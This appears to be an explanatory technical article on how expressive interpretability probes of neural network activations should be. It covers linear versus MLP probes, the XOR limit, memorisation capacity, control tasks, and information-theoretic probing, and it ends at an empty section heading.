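# Linear and Nonlinear Probes: How Expressive Should a Probe Be?

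## What is a probe, and what makes one more expressive?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry information about a chosen property. The network might be a language model, and the property might be the part of speech of a word or the truth of a sentence. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one for each word). Researchers turned to probes mainly because they could not tell what the vectors contained by looking at them. They still use probes on newer systems, and according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), they now also use directions that probes have found in a model's activations to steer the model.

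In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found little consensus on how expressive a probe should be. A less expressive probe can miss information that the representation contains, while a more expressive one can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation.

### From activations to a prediction

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer (and, in a language model, at each position in the text), it produces a list of d numbers called the activation or representation, written h. In Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA-2-13B, d is 5,120. To build a probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled examples through the network, saves the activation at one layer and position for each, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations. The network's weights stay frozen. The probe receives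 only h, not the original input.

The researcher fits the probe on one part of the labelled examples, the training data, and reports its accuracy on a separate part, the test data. Researchers often use a third part, the development set, to choose settings.

A linear probe gives each activation a score that is a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant:

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c = w·h + c

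The probe predicts yes if the score is above zero and no otherwise. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a typical probe on the activation at each sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark, in models such as OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s to a probability, and training picks the w and c that maximize the probability of the correct labels minus a penalty α‖w‖² on large weights. The paper uses the development set to choose α.

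With more than two labels, each label gets its own row of weights and its own constant, so the scores are Wh + c, where W is now a matrix and c a vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, small networks read a sequence such as 2 1 7 5 10 5, and a separate linear probe for each position recovers the number at that position from the network's final state. For this sequence, the probe for the second position should return 1.

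An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the scores. With one hidden layer the formula is

softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + c₁) + c₂), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Each row of W₁ computes a linear score, ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and W₂ takes weighted sums of the results. The extra expressiveness comes from ReLU, because without it the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear.

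A probe family is the set of functions that training can choose from, and a wider set makes the family more expressive. Every linear probe is also an MLP probe, because two hidden units can reproduce any linear score z as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). MLP probes can also compute nonlinear functions. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note that a network with a single hidden layer can learn any function, though this requires enough hidden units. For a yes-or-no property and activations with 4,096 coordinates, an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units also has far more adjustable numbers than a linear probe (4,098,001 versus 4,097).

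The definition of a probe doesn't limit how expressive it can be. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point to captioning systems in which engineers freeze an image encoder and train a whole language model on top of it. Formally, that language model is a probe of the encoder, but nobody would take its fluent English as evidence that the encoder contains English grammar.

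### The exclusive-or example

The smallest case in which linear and nonlinear probes differ in what they can compute has four possible inputs. Suppose a network's activation holds two bits, a and b, and the label is whether they differ. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

No linear probe gets all four cases right. Let the score be s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. For every case to be right, s(0, 1) and s(1, 0) must be above zero, so their sum must be too. Likewise, s(0, 0) and s(1, 1) must be at or below zero, so their sum must be too. But both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so these conditions contradict each other. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square with equal labels on opposite corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs. Jurafsky and Martin credit the original proof to Minsky and Papert in 1969.

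Three out of four is possible. The score a + b − 0.5 is right everywhere except at (1, 1). An MLP probe with two hidden units gets all four, with the score ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1):

| a | b | Correct label | Linear score a + b − 0.5 | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −0.5 (no) | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5 (yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
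| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 (yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1.5 (yes, wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 (no) |

The hidden layer moves the points so that a straight line can separate the labels. It sends both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), and it sends (1, 1) to (2, 1). Jurafsky and Martin show this with the same weights.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one reader reported a quick trial on a company's internal model that was consistent with the 75% ceiling. The two bits were whether a text began with the name Alice and whether a product review was positive. Linear probes scored above 90% on each bit but no more than 75% on their XOR, which is the most a linear probe can score if it can read only the two bits. The reader described the result as preliminary.

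Suppose the MLP probe scores 100%. The network may have encoded the label, with an earlier layer computing it and storing it as agreement or disagreement between two coordinates for later layers to decode with their own ReLUs. Or the network may have recorded a and b for unrelated reasons and never compared them, in which case the probe computed the label. The four activations and their labels are the same either way, so the probe and its accuracy are too, and more training data would not show which explanation is right.

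Outside knowledge sometimes makes one explanation more likely. Suppose a stands for "the sentence contains the word *not*" and b for "the claim without the *not* is true". Then a differs from b exactly when the sentence as written is true, which would be useful for a language model to compute. If a instead stands for "the sentence begins with Alice", the XOR has no obvious use, and we would suspect that the probe is computing it. This judgement depends on what the bits mean, because the probe's score is 100% in both cases.

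If the network also computed a third coordinate, equal to 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise, a linear probe could put all its weight on that coordinate and get every case right. Whether a linear probe can recover the XOR label therefore depends on the activation it is given, so it can fail at one layer and succeed at the next.

### Why a linear probe can still memorise

A linear probe with thousands of input dimensions is flexible enough to fit labels through its own training, so its success can't automatically be credited to the network. Crediting the network would be nearly right in two dimensions, where a linear probe can fit very little by itself.

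A linear probe on d-dimensional activations can fit any labels, even random ones, on d + 1 training examples, provided the points are in general position, meaning they do not all lie in one flat subspace of lower dimension, as three points on a line would. If +1 stands for yes and −1 for no, requiring each example's score to equal its label gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant). For points in general position, these equations have exactly one solution, whatever the labels. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore fit arbitrary labels on 4,097 such examples without error.

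Beyond that number the ability fades, but slowly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the exact count, which several earlier authors had also proved. Of the 2^N ways to label N points, a linear rule with D adjustable weights can produce

C(N, D) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1) ]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding the points one at a time. Suppose some linear boundary achieves a given labelling of the old points. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives one. Forcing the boundary through a given point leaves one fewer free weight, so C(N, D−1) labellings double. Hence C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1), and repeating the step yields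 the formula. For the corners of a square, N is 4 and D is 3 (two weights and a constant), so the count is 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. No linear boundary achieves the other two, which are XOR and its opposite.

When there are twice as many examples as weights (N = 2D), a linear rule can produce exactly half of all possible labellings, so Cover puts its capacity at two random patterns per adjustable weight. The probe with 4,097 weights therefore has a 50% chance of perfectly fitting 8,194 examples labelled by coin toss. A perfect fit is almost certain with 10% fewer examples and almost impossible with 10% more.

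Many probing datasets are smaller than this. The LessWrong post trained a probe with 5,121 adjustable numbers on 2,400 examples, 80% of a set of 3,000 statements about cities. As a check, its author also shuffled the network's weights, which should destroy any trace of whether a statement is true, and trained a probe for truth on the result. Its accuracy on the test statements was below 50%, worse than guessing. The likely reason, according to the discussion under the post, is that the probe learns coincidences in the training statements, such as statements that mention India being true more often. If mentioning India has no connection with truth in the full set, the test statements about India must be true less often, so relying on the coincidence lowers the probe's accuracy on them.

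In that case, the test data showed that the fit was empty. Too little training data can also hide something real. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 cases in a space of 5,376 dimensions and reports substantial overfitting. In a follow-up experiment, the score on one control measure rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 421 and 852. Someone who had stopped at 218 cases might have concluded that the activations held little of interest.

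A test set does not reveal every kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A linear probe on the language model ELMo still reached 71.2% accuracy on sentences outside the probe's training data, because words from the training data recurred in those sentences and the probe had memorised each word's tag.

### Four claims that one accuracy figure can suggest

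Belinkov found that authors had taken good probing results to show the quality of a representation, or the readability or extractability of some information in it, often without defining the word. Some went further and took them to show how the network does its task. At least four different claims are in play:

1. The information is present. Knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property, in whatever form the activation holds it. The formal measure is mutual information.
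2. The information is linearly decodable. A linear probe can read the property from activations on which it was not trained.
3. The network computed the property. Some layer did the work of deriving it from the input, and did not merely pass the ingredients along.
4. The network uses the property. If that part of the activation were different, the output would change accordingly.

In the two-bit example, a and b together determine the label, so the information is fully present, but a linear probe cannot decode it. We don't know whether the network computed the label or uses it.

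Linear decodability also does not establish that the network computed anything of note. A probe can easily read from an activation whether a text begins with "Alice" because the word is in the input. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear decodability does not show that the network uses a property, either. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which the property had the same value in every example the network was trained on, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations.

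A weaker probe is more likely to miss information that the network contains. When a linear probe reaches only 75% accuracy on the XOR label, for example, all the information may be there in a form the probe cannot read. A stronger probe is more likely to lead us to credit the network with a computation that the probe performed. An MLP probe can reach 100% on the same label even if the network never compared the two bits. Accuracy alone does not show whether either mistake has occurred.

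## Why keep a probe linear?

Many researchers respond to this problem by using only linear probes. They accept that such a probe will miss some information, because they can conclude more when it succeeds. The earliest argument for this came from work on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

### Linear probes as a measure of progress

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) begin by asking why a classifier needs intermediate layers. Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation alone, so mutual information with the correct class can only fall or stay level from one layer to the next. It therefore can't show what the layers accomplish. For example, the pixels of a savannah photograph hold at least as much information about whether it contains a lion as any later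 layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem by printing a photograph of a lion as a block of hexadecimal codes, which contain the whole picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them.

The last step of a standard classifier network is a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + c), so training has to make the earlier layers turn the input into features that a linear classifier can separate. A linear probe has the same form as that last step, so its error at an earlier layer shows how far this transformation has progressed.

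In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell at nearly every step from input to output. In ResNet-50, a much deeper network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block of layers. Probes on Inception v3, another photograph classifier, improved just as gradually. Some of its layers were so large (one had 426,320 coordinates) that Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 coordinates.

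The probes could also expose faults. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, deliberately deeper than necessary, and added a shortcut from the input to layer 64. With the shortcut, the network trained successfully, but the probes showed that it wasn't using layers 1 to 63, which carried no useful signal.

Linear probes also have the practical advantage that training them is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With enough training, a linear probe reaches the best fit that any linear probe can achieve, so a poor fit isn't due to an unlucky run. MLP probes lack this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

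This argument is strong for the last layer and the classes that the network learns to predict, but much weaker for other layers and properties. Davies and Khakzar point out that early and middle layers don't have to make the classes linearly separable, since later layers can still do so. Alain and Bengio themselves call the steady improvement an indirect consequence of the requirement on the last layer. A language model's last layer must make the next token linearly readable, but no comparable requirement applies to parts of speech.

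A drop in probe error doesn't always come from training, either. Before the MNIST network was trained, its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. Random layers can also raise the error. When Alain and Bengio passed linearly separable data through 32 untrained layers, the error climbed from about zero towards 50%, which is chance level. To see what training contributed, one has to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

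### What the next layer can read

A broader argument for linear probes is that they find information in a form the rest of the network can easily use. A unit in the next layer typically computes ReLU(w·h + c), and w·h + c is also the formula for a linear probe's score. If a linear probe can read a property, a single unit in the next layer could too, using the probe's weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds that most of a network's arithmetic is linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues also suspect that storing features nonlinearly is generally inefficient.

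Neuroscientists had made much the same argument about brains. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) reports that many of them use only linear decoders of brain activity, because they consider a linear map the most faithful model of how one brain region reads information from another. They call the danger of unrestricted decoders "decoding from the retina". A decoder may be able to identify an object from activity in the retina, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

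A linear probe tests how a feature can be read, which is a different matter from how the network stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. A linear probe bᵢ for feature i then returns

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

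The second part is interference from the other features. If up to k features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to recover them all grows roughly in proportion to k for a nonlinear decoder, but nearly as k² for linear probes. A network could store every feature as a straight direction and still have features that linear probes can't read accurately. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and an activation function to the probe does not significantly increase the number of features it can handle. This supports the accessibility argument, because a linear probe with those additions is a single unit of the next layer.

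One weakness of the argument is that a perfect linear probe does not guarantee that the next layer can make much use of the property. The probe only needs to score the yes cases above the no cases, and the margin can be arbitrarily small. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that when margins are tiny, two properties can each be linearly separable while "both hold" is not, even after a further layer of ReLU units. They therefore propose a stricter standard, in which a linear score must be within a small error ε of 1 for every yes case and of 0 for every no case. The next layer can easily combine two properties that meet this standard, but we can't determine from accuracy alone whether a probe meets it.

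The opposite problem is that the network can extract more information than a linear probe can. A layer has many units, and the next step can add up their outputs. In the XOR example, two hidden units and a weighted sum were enough to compute the label, so a network that represents a and b separately is only one layer away from a label on which a linear probe scores 75%. Ivanova and colleagues point out more generally that most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not faithfully represent what later layers compute.

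In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) conclude that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activation. For the last layer of a classifier, this gives a linear probe, in agreement with Alain and Bengio. For an attention head, the component through which a language model moves information between words, it gives a probe that scores each pair of words i and j as (Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ), where K and Q are learned matrices, and applies a softmax to the scores. Pimentel and colleagues trained new K and Q matrices on the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the grammatical tree of a sentence.

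Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 of them. When they forced the probe's key and query matrices to be equal, as an earlier, more constrained type of probe does, the best result was 23 bits. A researcher who used only the constrained probe would have underestimated what an attention head could extract by about 5 bits. But 28 bits is only what a head could extract. None of BERT's own heads had attention weights that strongly resembled the trees.

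### Keeping the probe from doing the work

The other main argument for linear probes is that their success can be credited mostly to the network. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of coordinates, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a camera to illustrate the problem with more powerful probes. We can train a powerful network to classify a camera's pictures, but we don't conclude that the camera has learned to classify. Belinkov quotes a stronger version of the argument from Hupkes and colleagues, who held that a complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use, while a linear one was thought to reveal those it does. But Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically shown that simpler probes are better at finding features with a causal role.

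Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by itself with a control task, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task but arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the labels are the random word tags described earlier, which are drawn from the 45 real tags, with common tags more likely to be chosen. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so only the probe can learn them.

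Hewitt and Liang's other task was to predict dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word points to the word it depends on, as an adjective points to its noun, and the probe has to find the position of that word. For the control task, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: it always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Predicting an edge involves a pair of words, so the simplest probe is bilinear. It scores position j as the target of word i by hⱼᵀAhᵢ + c, which is linear in either activation when the other is fixed.

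Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained the probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated text. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer of the MLPs, they obtained these results (in percent, with selectivity in percentage points):

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
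|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs were only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but their ability to memorise was more than 21 points higher. This is good evidence for using a linear probe on that task, since the extra expressiveness barely improved accuracy. The MLPs could have memorised a great deal, but the result doesn't prove that they reached 97.3% that way. Alain and Bengio had likened probes to thermometers, while Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend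 on their skill as well as their materials.

Much of the difference came from the size of the probe. With only 10 hidden units, a one-layer MLP still had 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A linear probe similarly limited to a rank-10 weight matrix, which reduces the activation to 10 numbers, had a selectivity of 33.0. Dropout, which switches off random coordinates during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

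The results for dependency edges give less support to simple probes. MLPs were still the most accurate on this task even after Hewitt and Liang chose settings for selectivity. The two-layer MLP scored 92.8% and the bilinear probe 91.0%, though the MLP's selectivity was 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about grammatical trees, and that an MLP is sometimes the right choice.

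Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to recognise, which helps with both the real and the random tags. When they replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network, the linear probe still reached 96.3%, so most of even a linear probe's accuracy on this task did not depend on what those layers had learned.

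*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found a similar pattern in more recent models. It ran control tasks on 25 models, up to the size of Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages, and linear probes were again more selective than MLPs on average. They predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, at every depth, usually with accuracy above 90% and selectivity of 40 to 60 points. For the word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), accuracy was high in the early layers but selectivity was close to zero, and Li and Subramani attributed the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. Selectivity could also be low even if the model represented dictionary forms very clearly, because a word's spelling almost always determines its dictionary form, so a probe that can recognise the word can do well on both the real task and the control task.

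### What selectivity does not measure

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. But a probe can also compute a systematic rule, such as XOR, in place of the network, and this takes very little capacity. An MLP with two hidden units has only about twice as many weights as a linear probe, so it can't memorise many more random tags. If the label were whether a word is plural or capitalised but not both, the MLP would probably be more selective than the linear probe, even though it did the comparison itself. Shrinking the hidden layer works well against memorisation, but it doesn't stop the probe from computing a rule like this.

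Hewitt and Liang may have seen something like this in their probes' mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the MLP combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun. However, the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", so combining signals may also have helped it in some cases.

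Control tasks are also hard to apply to whole sentences, as Belinkov notes. The method relies on words that recur, and most sentences occur only once. For a property such as the truth of a statement, it is unclear what to assign the random labels to.

Even a linear probe that has memorised nothing may detect a combination of features that the network never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer of ReLU units with random weights makes "a and b" linearly readable for every pair of input features, as long as only a few features are active at a time. If a and b are also linearly readable, so is their XOR, which equals a + b − 2(a and b). A linear probe could then score well on the XOR because the random layer had already made it readable, even though the network never learned it and has no use for it.

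## Why use the most powerful probe available?

Hewitt and Liang saw it as a problem that a probe can learn the task by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagreed. They argued that if the aim of probing is to measure how much information an activation holds about a property, researchers should use whichever probe performs best, however complex it is. Their argument rests on a short, correct piece of mathematics, which also led them to doubt whether probing made sense at all.

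### Cross-entropy as a bound on information

Let T be the label, such as a word's part of speech, and R the activation. The entropy of T measures how uncertain the label is before we look at the activation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A yes-or-no label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is yes 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains on average once we know the activation. Writing E for the average over activations and their labels, it is

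H(T|R) = −E[log₂ p(t|r)]

Mutual information is the difference, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

We can estimate H(T) by counting labels. H(T|R) is harder, because p(t|r) is the true probability of each label given the activation, which nobody knows. A probe supplies a guess at it, q(t|r), in the form of its softmax probabilities. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r), which is also the loss that training usually minimises. Subtracting the conditional entropy from it gives

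H_q(T|R) − H(T|R) = E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. It can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) for any activation is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), or Σq − Σp, which is at most zero. Reversing the sign gives the result. A probe's cross-entropy is therefore never below the conditional entropy, and

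I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The two sides are equal only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Any other probe underestimates the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy underestimates it least.

In the XOR example, with all four cases equally likely, the label has 1 bit of entropy and a and b determine it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy ignores the activation and always predicts 50%, which gives an estimate of 0 bits. The linear score that gets three cases right has a higher cross-entropy because it assigns a low probability to the correct label in the fourth. An MLP probe with two hidden units can bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, so its estimate approaches the correct 1 bit.

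The bound applies only to new examples, since a probe may have memorised its training labels. So Pimentel and colleagues recommend the probe that predicts best, which need not be the largest, despite their heading "Bigger Probes are Better". For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on development data and reported its result on test data.

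Researchers still use the bound. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) estimates how much vision transformers (a common type of image network) record about which features belong to the same object, such as whether the circle in a picture is the blue object. The paper compares probe families from linear to deep to find the lowest cross-entropy, and concludes that the network's summary of the whole image holds less than half of this information. The bound alone can't establish that, since it only shows that the summary holds at least as much as the best probe found.

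### The dispute with simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's distinction between structure in the representation and learning by the probe a false dichotomy. A probe can only learn to predict the labels of new examples if the activations carry information about those labels, so the two are not distinct in terms of information. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words, and point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

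They even used the "Systems" example to argue for the MLP. The MLP may have mislabelled that word more often, they argued, but it was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must give a misleading picture more often. This reply is weak for parts of speech, where the MLP was barely more accurate, but stronger for dependency edges, where the MLPs had a clear lead.

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) objected to linear tests because most layers aren't trained to be linearly readable. Davies and Khakzar later made much the same objection. A failed linear test therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks a property, though this isn't evidence that networks store properties nonlinearly.

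Saphra and Lopez did not recommend powerful probes either. A complex probe's accuracy depends on the probe's design, so in their view it measures neither how much information the model holds nor the form that information takes. When they applied a small nonlinear probe at different stages of a language model's training, the probe's results stayed fairly stable while the model changed a great deal. They preferred to compare the model's layers with those of a separate network trained to predict the tags.

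### Why the answer is known in advance

Alain and Bengio observed that mutual information cannot rise from layer to layer. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: for any function f, I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Pimentel and colleagues noticed that BERT probably loses no information at all. They assume that it never produces the same activation for two different sentences. Sentences form a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, while activations lie in a continuous space, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. BERT then has an inverse, a function that takes the activations back to the sentence. With S for the sentence, applying the inequality twice gives

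I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The paper concludes that if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in these activations is "nonsensical", because we know the answer before running the experiment. A similar theorem now exists for experiments that change activations instead of reading them.

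The proof doesn't assume that the network is trained, so it also applies to an untrained one, provided that no two sentences collide by producing the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that collisions have probability zero in decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same final activation.

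They then recovered the text itself. Their algorithm runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one whose activation matches the recorded activation, and then moves on to the next token. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activation at every position and the model's own weights, so it is very different from an ordinary probe. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also explains that invertibility here covers only the activations that real text produces, since the transformer's components are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors.

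Activations can contain information that no probe could extract in practice. Suppose we encrypt every activation with a strong cipher and one fixed key. The mutual information with part of speech would not change, because the key could decrypt each activation. But no probe that anyone could train on the encrypted activations would predict the tags better than guessing from how common each tag is. Its estimate would be about 0 bits when the truth might be 3. That would still be a valid lower bound, but an almost useless one, and we couldn't tell this from the probe's results.

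In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same point with an even simpler code. If we give every sentence its own number, that number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does, but BERT's representation is obviously more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

An equation from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, makes the difficulty precise. A probe's cross-entropy splits into three parts:

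H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + the probe's error

where the error is the averaged divergence from the derivation above. If no layer loses information, the first two parts are the same at every layer. Any difference between layers in the probes' cross-entropy is then a difference in the error, which is precisely what the search for the best probe tries to remove. Perfect probes would give every layer the same score, and the raw text would get that score too.

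### Measuring the gain over a baseline

One response is to measure how much an activation adds to something simpler. Pimentel and colleagues call this the gain. If c(R) is a simpler representation that one can compute from the activation, then

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

and the difference between two probes' cross-entropies gives an estimate of it. They compared the multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. The gain should therefore show what BERT's use of context contributes. They tested 11 languages, of which four appear here (all figures in bits):

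| Language | Entropy of part of speech | Cross-entropy from BERT | Cross-entropy from fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and never by more than 9% of the label's entropy. For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on (such as subject or object), BERT beat fastText in every language, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most words are hardly ambiguous in their part of speech, so predicting it is a poor test of how a model uses context.

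BERT is long out of date, but its negative estimated gains over fastText still show that a probe can miss information. The true gain can't be negative, because anyone who can recover the word from BERT's activation can look up its fastText vector. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's activations can leave no more than that, but the BERT probe left 0.36. Sampling error aside, the best of 50 MLPs therefore missed at least 0.13 bits of available information. The paper attributed the negative gains to limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

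With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence gives about a word's part of speech, beyond what the word itself gives. That amount is a property of the language, such as Turkish or English, and would be the same for any invertible network, so better probes would not make the gain a measure of BERT.

With imperfect probes, it also matters how we compare a representation with a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that holds only the part-of-speech information that the word alone does not determine. A probe on it would score worse than one on the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information we want. Their conditional probing instead gives one probe both the baseline and the activation, and the other the baseline and a vector of zeros. With linear probes for parts of speech on ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score gave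 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

An added input can also improve a probe without containing new information. In an example from *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the baseline is a number O, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the chance of a yes depends only on O². A linear probe on O can't use this, because −1 and 1 lie on opposite sides of 0. Adding O² as a second input lowers the probe's cross-entropy by about 0.04 bits, although O already determines O².

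A more expressive probe avoids that problem but can still show a false gain. For image classifiers, Liang and colleagues replaced the record of which answers were correct with random labels that depended only on the classifier's confidence. Signals about how the classifier had routed its computation could therefore add no information beyond that confidence. MLP probes still showed a gain from these signals in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes showed none. The false gains arose because training kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy, whereas the comparison used measures of probability quality, such as cross-entropy. Selecting by cross-entropy removed them, but the corrected comparison missed a real signal of about 0.007 bits in all 40 trials.

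### Information that a limited probe can use

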